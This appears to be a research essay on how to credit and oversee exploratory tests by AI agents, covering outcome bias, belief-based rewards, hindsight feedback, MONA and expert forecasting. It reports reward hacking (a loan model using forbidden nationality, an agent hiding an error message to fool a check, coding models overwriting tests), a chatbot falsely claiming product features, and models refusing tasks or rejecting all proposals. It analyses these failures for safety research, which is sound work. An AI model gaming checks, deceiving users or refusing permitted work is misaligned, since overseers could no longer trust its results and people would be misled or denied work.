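GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit. This matters little in a two-step task, but Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, notes that agents' tasks often take 10 to 100 turns or more. A pointless test gains credit if the attempt succeeds, and a well-chosen one loses credit if the agent then gets the repair wrong. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, call the second case an "honorable failure". These errors average out over enough attempts, but repeating long tasks takes a lot of compute.

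To measure what one test contributed, a researcher can restore the exact situation before it, run the task both with the test and with some substitute, and compare the average results. Zhang proves that this works if everything else about the two sets of runs is the same. Logs alone may not show whether a test helped or hurt. Suppose an agent tested in half of its runs and every run succeeded. The logs would look the same whether it tested exactly where it would otherwise have failed or skipped the test exactly where testing would have broken something.

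### Rewards for learning itself

An outcome reward can't reinforce a test that the agent never tries. Exploration bonuses address this by adding a reward for learning, regardless of how the task turns out. A novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. A prediction-error bonus rewards the agent when a program fails to predict something about the situation, so the bonus shrinks as the situation becomes familiar. An information-gain bonus rewards changes in the agent's beliefs.

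Yang and colleagues find that most exploration in language-model training comes from simpler sources, such as randomness in the model's choice of words and an entropy bonus that keeps those choices from becoming too predictable. Researchers have also adapted the older bonuses, including random network distillation, in which one network is trained to match the outputs of another whose weights are random and fixed. The trained network matches them well only on inputs like those it has already seen, so a large error indicates a new kind of input. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) includes this bonus among its comparison methods for language-model agents and gives it only when the agent fails its task. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) uses it for mathematical reasoning.

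These bonuses encourage an agent to try new behaviour during training, which may not help it learn about its current task. Once an agent has run a diagnostic test many times, the test is no longer novel and earns almost no bonus, even if each new fault requires it. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent can also earn some novelty bonuses by writing nonsense. *CDE* (2025) limits the damage by capping its bonus at a fraction of the task reward. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* separates exploration from the training of the final model, and finds that the final model is better than the starting model even when the bonus is very large.

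### Good tests that look wasted

For the agent with even odds, testing first yields 90 whatever the cause. The test leaves it 10 worse off if its guess would have been right and 90 better off if its guess would have been wrong, for an average gain of 40. But a judge who asks in each case whether the test left the agent better off will disapprove of half of these tests. An agent that is 80% sure of X still gains 10 on average by testing, and the same judge will disapprove of 80% of its tests.

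Looking at more cases helps if the judge adds up the gains and losses. Over ten faults, the first agent's tests gain more than they lose unless at least nine of its guesses would have been right, which has a probability of about 1%. But if the judge only marks each test as helpful or wasteful, the first agent's marks cancel out and the second agent's are mostly "wasteful", however many cases there are.

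People judge decisions by their outcomes even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of 15 medical decisions, including the relevant probabilities, and asked them to rate the thinking behind each from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). On average, students rated the same decision 0.70 points higher when it turned out well than when it turned out badly.

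In four of the cases, a doctor chose between two diagnostic tests. The patient was equally likely to have either of two diseases, and the tests were equally good once the chances of successful treatment were taken into account. On average, students rated the choice of test −0.07 or −0.22 when the treatment succeeded, depending on which disease the test had indicated, and −1.30 or −1.35 when it failed. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people online and again found that outcomes affected judgments.

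In another of Baron and Hershey's studies, which used gambles, people judged a choice more favorably when the rejected option turned out badly. This suggests that people would undervalue a test that confirms what the agent would have guessed, because going straight to the repair would have worked.

Judging afterwards doesn't reliably expose useless tests either. In three of the medical cases, a doctor ordered a test that was too inaccurate to affect the treatment. The students still approved of the decision to test, with average ratings between 1.15 and 1.40. When the doctor ignored a negative result and treated the patient anyway, the students rated that decision to test about the same whether or not the patient recovered.

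However, Baron and Hershey consider outcomes fair evidence when the decision-maker knew things the judge does not, especially if the decision-maker might lie about them. An overseer who can't see an agent's doubt is in the judge's position. When the test finds Y, the overseer learns about the fault and also gets some evidence that the agent was right to doubt X.

### Scoring the change in belief

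One remedy for outcome bias is to score how far the agent's beliefs moved towards the truth, instead of whether the task succeeded. A perfect test raises the first agent's probability for the true cause from 50% to 100%, whether that cause is X or Y, so the test earns the same score either way. Gross and Bergstrom's model of peer review also values results by changes in belief, but this score uses the agent's own beliefs.

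A common version of this score is the increase in the logarithm of the probability that the agent assigns to the right answer. The table compares the average reward for the perfect test under this score and two other methods, assuming the agent's probabilities are accurate.

| Reward for the test | Agent at even odds | Agent 80% sure | Agent 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over guessing, after the cost of 10 | 40 | 10 | −5 |
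| 1 if the test changed the outcome for the better, −1 if not | 0 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Rise in the log-probability of the true cause | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The belief score ranks the three agents correctly, but it still rewards the agent that is 95% sure for testing, even though that agent would do better not to test. Subtracting about 0.33 from the score for each test would correct this, because that is the average score at 90% certainty, where testing breaks even. The right amount to subtract would be different if the repair were worth more or the test cost less.

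*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber and colleagues, 2026) used this score to train small language models to play Twenty Questions, in which a player has 20 yes-or-no questions to find a secret word. After each answer, the training method rewarded any increase in the probability that the model gave to the right word. It also rewarded final success and penalised wasted turns. A model with 1.7 billion parameters found the word in 24.8% of games, compared with 16.5% after training on outcomes without the reward for increased probability. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 33.7%, compared with 24.4%. The models also repeated fewer questions, and their advantage carried over to a murder-mystery game and simulated customer service.

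Training worked best when the belief reward had a weight of 0.1 and collapsed when the weight was 0.5 or more. Auzina and colleagues also found training most stable when they rewarded rises in belief without penalising falls. This leaves a loophole, since an agent can lose confidence without penalty and then earn a reward for regaining it. For the weak test in the first section, which could never change the agent's choice of repair, ignoring the falls raises the average score from about 0.05 to 0.15.

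The method also requires the right answer during training. A trainer who plants faults in software knows their causes, but nobody knows the answers to open scientific questions. *A²TGPO* (2026) describes a similar reward for agents that search for answers. The reward for each search is the change in the probability of the known answer, and the final step receives the reward for the task.

Kong and colleagues need no answer key because they measure whether new information changes what the agent does next. They compare the probability of the agent's next action after a reply with the probability of the same action if the reply had contained no information. In the weak-test example, an agent that always picks its best repair would choose repair A either way, so the test would score zero. This score is therefore closer to the value of information than a measure of belief change is.

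A misleading reply can also change the agent's next action, so Kong and colleagues combine this score with the outcome reward. The information score counts most when all attempts at a task do about equally well or badly, because outcomes then provide little guidance. On tasks that included clarifying what a user wanted and collaborative coding, the method did 14% to 16% better than GRPO-based methods.

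Scoring each step separately can still fail to credit the early steps of an inquiry that produces its answer only at the end. In the five-step inquiry described earlier, the agent learns nothing about the cause until the last step, so the first four steps score zero for immediate learning. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), which trains models to ask users questions, adds a score for where a question leads, but only if the question itself draws out something new. The method counts any other question as a wasted turn, so the first four steps would still get no credit for making the final discovery possible.

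### Showing raters the consequences

Another approach keeps an overseer's ratings but changes when the overseer gives them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise people on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer could not. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked the chatbot questions before deciding whether to buy.

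With immediate feedback, a rater judged the conversation as soon as the customer had decided. With hindsight feedback, the rater first saw a simulation of what happened next, such as the customer finding out whether the television had 8K resolution. A larger language model played the customer, simulated the consequences and rated the conversations. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each task this way. As the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, its ratings rose but customers made worse purchases, because it learned to claim features that the products lacked.

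Liang and colleagues then tested two trained shopping chatbots with 200 people. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Utility was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
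| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before seeing the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one was much worse for them. This supports waiting for results when an agent can sway the rater's expectations. It is weaker evidence for doing the same with tests, because the chatbots gave advice instead of investigating anything, the participants received prewritten replies, and a clear requirement made success easy to judge.

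Hindsight works here because the chatbot's claims don't influence the simulated consequences. Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to deceive even if the simulator makes mistakes. But those mistakes can still hide the value of a test. If a simulator assigns cause X the same 95% probability that the overseer does, applying repair A immediately will score better on average than testing first, so training on those results would still teach the agent not to test.

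### When approval depends on outcomes

Rewarding results can bring back the problem that MONA was designed to prevent. In MONA's loan experiment, a model had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan using only the new text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A model that used nationality could therefore earn more reward.

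To test whether a model was doing this, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application. The change sharply reduced the performance of the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, so its decisions had depended on nationality. It made no difference to the performance of the model trained with MONA.

They then kept MONA's short-sighted training but changed how they computed approval. They gave the rewritten application to a frozen model, which training did not alter, and let it make the loan decision instead of having a language model rate the application. The reward for that decision became the approval score. The agent could no longer coordinate with a later version of itself that was also learning, but it could still learn what influenced the frozen model. The reward hack came back, and nationality affected the decisions again.

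The approval score correctly measured which applications led to high rewards, but the reward favoured something the researchers had forbidden. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its consequences. Their experiment used an artificial task in which cheating was sure to be rewarded, so it shows that the problem can return, but not how often it would in practice.

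Farquhar and colleagues also respond to Liang and colleagues, arguing that hindsight feedback targets flattery and false claims, which can earn a high rating in one step. MONA instead targets hacks that take several steps, which feedback based on consequences can reward. For future systems more capable than people, Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be safer to judge actions in advance and use other methods against single-step deception.

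### Useful surprises and unwanted ones

An outcome reward credits whatever led to success, including tests that the overseer would have refused. This is its main advantage over prior approval, but the reward also credits inquiries that help the agent cheat. Suppose an automated check judges a repair by looking for an error message. The agent finds out how the check works, which takes 10 off its reward, then hides the message without fixing the fault. It ends up with a reward of 90, the same as it would earn by testing honestly and making the right repair.

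Language models already do similar things. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) cites coding models that overwrote tests or deleted parts of them to pass. Research agents can influence the information sources that determine their reward, a related problem that *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls "tool-call hacking".

Whether outcome rewards are worth using depends on how often cheating is rewarded and how much harm it does. Suppose they teach the agent to test honestly on most faults, with a true value of 90 each, but to cheat on the rest, with a true value of −10 each. If an agent that always guesses would be worth 50 per fault, outcome rewards are better as long as the agent cheats on fewer than 40% of faults. If each fault hidden by cheating later causes a further 1,000 of damage, the limit falls to about 3.6%.

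Supporters of judging by results can make cheating less rewarding by scoring what the agent learned about the true cause, since it learns nothing about that from studying the automated check. This helps only partly, because the agent still gets the outcome reward if it cheats. They can also have an overseer examine how a success came about before rewarding it. As with AlphaGo's Move 37, the overseer may be able to see the value of a surprising test afterwards that they would have refused beforehand. But the agent then has a reason to make its successes look well-earned, and an overseer might not notice a hidden use of nationality even after seeing the result.

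Supporters of prior approval can let the overseer learn from results without using them to reward the agent directly. After seeing Y turn up in half of the faults with a certain error message, the overseer would stop being 95% sure of X and start scoring tests higher in advance. A single lucky result or successful hack would not by itself earn the agent any reward. But if the overseer repeatedly mistakes hacks for successes, they will start approving the steps that lead to hacks.

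## Can experts tell in advance which experiments will pay off?

An overseer who approves experiments one at a time has to forecast what each is worth. An overseer who forecasts well will reject few good experiments, but if experts forecast badly, the case is stronger for approving a budget or judging each experiment by its result. Since 2025, several groups have tested how well experts make such forecasts, mostly in AI research, where results arrive in hours or weeks.

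The tests measure three different abilities: predicting whether an idea will succeed, agreeing with other experts, and choosing a useful series of experiments. An overseer can have one without the others. Suppose one experiment has a 95% chance of confirming what everyone expects, and a second, which costs the same, is equally likely to confirm or contradict it. Someone asked which is more likely to succeed will pick the first. But if each experiment settles its question, the second is worth about five times as much by the measure in Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example. An overseer who predicts success accurately and approves experiments on that basis will therefore reject the more informative one.

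### Predicting which idea will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 specialists in language technology, five for each of five topics, to compare pairs of ideas for the same goal, such as two methods of getting a language model to break its safety rules. For each pair, they had to say which idea had done better on a set of standard benchmarks, according to published results. The specialists spent an average of nine minutes on each pair, and about two-thirds of them had published on their topic.

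The panels' majority votes were right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance. With so few pairs, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 63%.

The best expert on each topic did better, at 60.0% overall. But Wen and colleagues identified them by their scores on the same pairs. If five people guess at random on nine pairs each, the best of the five will average about 69%, so a score of 60.0% is no evidence that some experts could tell which experiments would pay off. Individual experts also agreed with their panel's majority 75.1% of the time, but each expert's own vote counts towards that majority, and five people guessing at random would agree with theirs 69% of the time.

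Not all the errors were random. On pairs where the more mathematically complex idea had done worse, the experts often chose it anyway.

A language model trained on 6,000 earlier pairs did better than the panels. Using a program that looked up related papers, it chose correctly on 64.4% of the 45 pairs and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Before training, it scored about 52% on the larger set. Its lead over the panels is only seven pairs out of 45, but the larger result shows that past research contains usable clues about what will work. The model also scored 63.6% on 35 unpublished ideas, so an overseer might get useful help from such a forecaster.

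In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) checked experts' forecasts about research ideas by having people carry the ideas out. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea within a topic the researcher had chosen. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with the ones reviewers had given the ideas alone.

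| Average score, out of 10 | Expert ideas before | Expert ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas started significantly ahead on all four measures and fell significantly further. They finished behind, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. More importantly for an overseer, an idea's score beforehand was mostly a weak predictor of its score afterwards. The AI ideas that most excited reviewers tended to be less exciting once someone had carried them out.

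These reviewers overrated unfamiliar ideas rather than holding them back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now old, so the study is better evidence about reviewers than about what AI can propose today. The study's scores also don't measure how much the researchers learned. A researcher who spends 100 hours finding that a promising method fails has learned something, even if the resulting paper gets a 3.

A probability would help an overseer more than a choice between two ideas. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an OpenAI test in which a model estimates the probability that a biology experiment will support a given hypothesis. The test uses 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public. An accurate forecaster could identify experiments whose results are uncertain, but the overseer would also need to know which decisions depend on those results.

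### Agreeing about what is worth doing

Often nobody can check whether a research proposal was worth pursuing, so researchers compare experts' judgments with each other. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, who had discussed the proposals separately.

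The preferences matched 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after, so discussion did not bring the judgments closer together overall. Agreement was clearly above chance only when a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion. In those cases, which made up only 65 of the 353 comparisons, agreement was 68%.

The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with that researcher's preference 77% of the time. A stricter comparison, possible for 50 of the pairs, gives 83%.

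An overseer who must rule on every request can't skip the hard ones, so the figures near 50% are a better guide to everyday approval than the 77%. But the confident cases suggest that an overseer could refuse a harmless experiment only when they feel strongly it is a poor one, and otherwise let the agent decide.

Even strong agreement wouldn't prove the experts right, because nobody carried out the proposals, and researchers with similar training may share the same mistake. Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and traced 23% of disagreements to different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. The repair example is similar, since both parties understand the test but disagree about the odds. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. In 17% someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about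 earlier work. An overseer can fix these last two problems without becoming a better forecaster.

AI models reproduce these preferences poorly. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the benchmark's choices, narrowly above chance. Guessing could explain the other models' scores, which were all close to 50%. A company that replaced its human overseers with one of these models would therefore get different decisions, though not necessarily worse ones, since the benchmark's answers are themselves preferences.

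Experienced editors also disagree with each other. For *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) recruited 48 editors and editorial board members in management research. Each sorted eight short pitches, from a set of 120, into four tiers. The correct tier was that of the journal that had published the finished article. When the editors' majority vote was not tied, it was right 41.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual raters agreed barely more often than chance would predict, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.03 and 0.05, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

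The editors were at a disadvantage because Gong and colleagues had removed the methods and results from the pitches. A small language model trained on past publications reached 59.2% on the same text, while 11 leading models without that training averaged 31.1%. A model trained this way learns what a field has tended to publish, so if journals have undervalued exploratory studies, an automated overseer trained on their decisions will probably undervalue them too.

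In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to an overseer's question by asking whether a proposed experiment can properly test its hypothesis. They reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and labelled them sound or unsound according to reviewers' scores. Twelve AI models then judged the proposals without seeing any results.

With ordinary instructions, the models approved 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the unsound ones. When told to reject anything not clearly strong, they approved 36% of the sound proposals and 20% of the unsound ones. The gap between the two approval rates went from 18 points to 16, so on average the stricter instructions made the models approve fewer proposals without making them better at telling good designs from bad. Under the strict instructions, GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, but Claude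 Opus 4.6 became more accurate.

The labels are imperfect because the conference reviewers had seen full papers. When Ho and colleagues instead used the judgments of machine-learning researchers who had seen only the proposals, the models still approved about 65% of the unsound ones under ordinary instructions. So the wording of its instructions can lead an automated overseer to approve bad experiments or block good ones. Neither tendency would have much to do with the agent's private uncertainty.

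### Choosing experiments in sequence

An agent at work usually runs one experiment at a time and uses what it learns to choose the next, rather than picking a single winner from a list. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well people and models do this on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The person or model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results. A separate agent, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code, so programming skill did not affect the comparison.

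Each run could use one H100, a processor widely used to train AI, for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. They compared how much computing time the model and the expert needed to reach the same score.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that ratio, a model needs about 17 hours to match what the expert achieves in 40. The comparison favors the experts, because it uses the best of about three human attempts on each task but the average of six model runs. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The result covers only seven tasks, because Opus 5.5 refused to do one.

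The score measures how quickly a series of experiments leads to a better result. It comes closer to measuring the value of information than a forecast of success does, because a failed experiment can help by redirecting the search. But most experiments in the series also test a possible improvement, so the score doesn't isolate how well anyone chooses experiments purely for what they reveal.

The results of training a model vary with the random numbers used to start it, so a small improvement may be luck. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with different random numbers. Repeating an experiment doesn't improve the method, so almost all of its value is the information it provides. The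 human experts saw the value of an information-gathering action that the model rarely took, and as overseers they might have asked for more tests rather than fewer.

An agent that forecasts well may also need fewer experiments. As Jaffe and Sherburn note, a researcher who can predict a result can use the computing time for a question that is still open. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. If a better agent runs fewer tests because it can already predict the results, the drop doesn't mean that anyone has suppressed testing.

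Each task provided a quick and reliable score, which made the tasks easier than much real research. In a variant of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, and the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert baseline to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and the experts in the baseline still had the scores. In almost every run, the models built their own way to measure progress, which is a form of information-gathering.

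*IdeaTaste* (2026) gives a less favourable picture of AI judgment. Zhong, Xu and colleagues gave six language models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They compared the proposals with papers that people published in 2026. To set a human standard, they measured how closely the 2026 papers matched one another. The proposals reached about 26% of that standard for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. They often shared a problem or motivation with a human paper, but much less often shared a concrete approach or research plan.

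Zhong and colleagues had experts review AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that matched no paper got the worst ratings, and AI proposals fell furthest behind the human papers on expected success. This suggests that most of the unmatched proposals were weak, rather than good ideas that everyone else had missed. But that conclusion relies on experts predicting success from a description, which the panels in Wen and colleagues' study could not do. The human authors also had an advantage because they could draw on work that appeared after the models' literature ended.

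The two results are compatible. Jaffe and Sherburn fixed the research problem and gave the models feedback after every experiment, while Zhong and colleagues left the problem open and gave no experimental results. Zhong and colleagues also used lighter models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The models in Jaffe and Sherburn's study did not succeed through originality, since none of 540 of the models' submissions contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either. On this evidence, an overseer has more reason to let an agent choose its tests within an approved question than to let it choose the question.

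### When the agent chooses better than the overseer

Suppose an agent can pick the more informative of two experiments 70% of the time, and an overseer can do so 60% of the time. If the overseer always insists on their own choice, the better experiment runs 60% of the time instead of 70%. If their errors are independent, the agent is right in about 61% of the cases where the two disagree, so the overseer does best to let the agent choose even then.

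The overseer's opinion is still useful, because when the two agree, the chance that they have picked the better experiment rises to 78%. The choice is much less certain when they disagree, so running both experiments is most likely to be worth the cost in those cases. An overseer could respond to a disagreement by paying for a second experiment instead of refusing the first.

The 2.3 figure gives a rough idea of how much computing bad refusals might waste on tasks like those in Jaffe and Sherburn's study. If approval lowered Opus 5.5 to the best expert's level, the same result would take 2.3 times as much computing, or 15% more at the bottom of the interval. More could be wasted if overseers refuse experiments without suggesting better ones, because the agent then has neither its own choice nor the expert's.

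This reasoning assumes that the agent and overseer want the same thing, and that choosing the wrong experiment is equally bad either way. But an agent that is better at finding informative experiments may also be better at finding out how to cheat. A dangerous experiment also needs a separate check, however informative it is.

Experts who are worse at choosing experiments aren't necessarily worse at approving them, because they may see the point of an experiment they would never have thought of once the agent proposes it. Jaffe and Sherburn's experts designed their own experiments and didn't review the model's, so their lower efficiency doesn't show how many of its good experiments they would have refused. The panels in Wen and colleagues' study judged other people's ideas, but they were predicting success, not deciding whether to approve the ideas. None of these studies directly measures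 whether an overseer would refuse the more informative experiment.

### A study that would settle it

Jaffe and Sherburn's setup could be adapted to test whether experts can tell in advance which experiments will pay off. It already has a program that checks each proposed experiment against the rules before it runs. A new study could add expert review and compare three groups of runs. In the first, the agent would not need an expert's approval. In the second, an expert would approve or refuse each experiment. In the third, software would refuse experiments at random, at the same rate as the experts.

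The random refusals are needed because any refusal can slow an agent down. If runs with expert approval did worse than runs with random refusals, the experts would be blocking the wrong experiments. If the expert-approval runs did better, the experts would be screening out poor experiments, and the runs without approval would show whether this was worth the delay. Six runs of each of eight tasks in all three groups would make 144 runs. At $282 each, they would cost about $41,000 before paying the experts. The researchers could also carry out the refused experiments afterwards to see their results.

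This would show whether expert approval helps, but not whether private uncertainty causes the harm. To find out, researchers could plant faults in software and give the agent logs that the overseer doesn't see. They could choose faults for which a test and an immediate repair are worth the same given the logs, as in the repair example when the agent is 90% sure of the cause. Each overseer would see either a request to test or a request to repair, and the difference in approval rates would measure overseers' bias against testing.

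Researchers would need about 290 decisions of each kind to detect a difference between 80% and 70% approval, and more if each overseer makes several decisions. With 45 of each kind, the same as the number of pairs in Wen and colleagues' comparison, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 26 percentage points or more.

The same study could compare the remedies. Some overseers would see the logs, and others would first predict what the agent will do if they refuse. If private uncertainty is the cause, sharing the logs should shrink the gap most among overseers who had been confident about the fault. If overseers neglect what the agent will do next, asking them to predict it should shrink the gap even without the logs. If overseers approve tests as often as equally valuable repairs without either remedy, the argument that stepwise approval suppresses information-gathering would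 be much weaker, at least for software faults.

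## Does review before the work select against exploratory research?

Experts' bad forecasts hold back exploration overall only if they are consistently biased against it. Grant review is a good place to look for this bias because panels of scientists have spent decades deciding which studies to fund.

### Renewals at the National Institutes of Health

The R01 is the main NIH grant for a project led by an independent scientist, who can compete to renew it when it ends. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, analysed 103,164 R01 funding periods from 1980 to 2015, of which NIH renewed 45%. They used the papers from each period to measure risk in four ways, then compared renewal rates for the riskiest and safest work.

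| Kind of risk | What counted as risky | Renewal rate of the riskiest work compared with the safest |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the most and least cited papers | 9.5 points lower |
| Disruption | Later papers cite the work but not the research it built on | 11.1 points lower |
| Pivoting | Combinations of topics that were new to the scientist | 6.9 points lower |
| Standing out | Combinations of topics that similar grant holders were not proposing | 4.0 points lower |

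The comparisons adjust for the scientist's age and record, the institution, the review panel and the year, among other things. On the first measure, the renewal rate was about 51% for the safest work and 42% for the riskiest. At those rates, 14% of the safest projects would be renewed three times, compared with 7% of the riskiest.

Novelty had the opposite effect. Grants whose papers combined topics that had only recently appeared together in the medical literature were more likely to be renewed, and the increase was about as large as the decrease for risky grants. A project can be novel without being risky, so reviewers may welcome novelty while avoiding risk.

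Reviewers could be right to penalize risk, but Azoulay and Greenblatt give two reasons to think the penalty is too large. It was larger for new investigators and tended to be larger in novel areas, where reviewers know least about what a project might be worth. And among renewed grants, the riskier ones went on to produce work that patents cited more often, as one would expect if they had been held to a higher standard. On the extreme-outcomes measure, however, the second result reversed after adjusting for the scientist's earlier output.

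These are correlations, and they cover only grants that had already been funded once. Azoulay and Greenblatt think the correlations therefore underestimate the penalty, since the riskiest proposals may never have been funded. But a renewal panel also sees what the first grant produced. A risky project that failed has few results to show, so some of the penalty may come from judging past results rather than future plans. Even scientists who had signalled a change of direction in their original proposals won fewer renewals after making that change. An overseer who sets an agent's next budget by its last results could penalize risky work in the same way.

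Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do funding agencies select and enable risky research*, studied European Research Council grants, using novelty as a stand-in for risk. They cautiously interpret one finding as a lesson learned that risk is not rewarded. The NIH results are a reason to be careful about using novelty to measure risk.

### Expertise, novelty and bad news

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at a US medical school. They had 142 medical researchers each score 15 short proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, without knowing who had written them. Researchers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field. The nearest reviewers scored about one point out of ten lower than the most distant. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts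 notice more flaws.

An expert who takes a point off every proposal in a competition doesn't change the ranking. But when an overseer approves any action that scores above a fixed standard, the same strictness would block more actions of every kind, including tests.

The proposals with the most unusual combinations of topics also scored lower. Almost all of the drop came from the most novel fifth, and among the rest, slightly more novel proposals scored higher. Because the researchers could not assign novelty at random, they could not rule out that very novel ideas really are worse on average. This may not conflict with the NIH result on novelty, because the medical school's reviewers judged untried ideas, while NIH's renewal panels judged scientists who had already published on theirs.

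Reviewers may also react more strongly to criticism than to praise. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021), 369 reviewers scored 97 medical research proposals on scales of eight or nine points. Most then saw invented scores, supposedly from other reviewers, and could change their own. Compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores lowered theirs by 0.76 points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. If half of a panel saw lower scores and half saw higher ones, the average would fall by about 0.15.

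The evidence for this asymmetry is weaker than those figures suggest. Only reviewers who had given middling scores were randomly assigned to see either higher or lower scores. Their own scores fell by 0.63 after they saw lower ones and rose by 0.56 after they saw higher ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was wider, 0.91 down and 0.51 up, when Lane and colleagues compared the same reviewer's reactions to different proposals. *Peer review* (2022) reports that in a separate experiment with mock reviews, a proposal's risks predicted its scores more strongly than its strengths did.

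Such a bias would hurt any proposal with visible weaknesses. Exploratory proposals probably have more of them because nobody has worked out the details yet, but Lane and colleagues' main comparison doesn't test whether the bias hurts those proposals more.

### How an average treats a divided panel

NIH averages its reviewers' scores and, with few exceptions, funds proposals in order of average score until the money runs out. Suppose five reviewers score two proposals from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and there is money for only one.

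| Proposal | Scores | Average | Median | Average plus 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides the panel | 9, 9, 8, 3, 2 | 6.2 | 8 | 7.1 |
| Acceptable to everyone | 7, 7, 7, 6, 6 | 6.6 | 7 | 6.6 |

The second proposal has the higher average score, although three of the five reviewers scored the first higher than anyone scored the second. Either of the other two rules would reverse the decision.

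Averaging correctly favors the second proposal if scores measure what a project is worth and each reviewer is equally likely to be right. But a scale that stops at 9 can't show how valuable a breakthrough would be. If a 9 represents a value above 10 and every other score is worth its face value, the first proposal is better.

The last column follows the preferences of 313 biomedical researchers in *Choose Your Moments*, who chose among real project descriptions with invented review scores. They had a modest preference for projects that divided reviewers, accepting an average score 0.1 points lower for each extra point of variance in the scores. Taking this preference into account would change roughly 5% of funding decisions, or 10% with the preferences of researchers who knew the topic best. The study shows what scientists say they would fund, but not whether projects that divide reviewers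 turn out better.

Averaging reviewers' scores selects against exploratory work only if such work divides reviewers. Boudreau and colleagues found that highly novel proposals received lower scores overall, but that their scores were no more spread out than those of other proposals. Favoring proposals that divided reviewers would therefore not have helped the novel ones.

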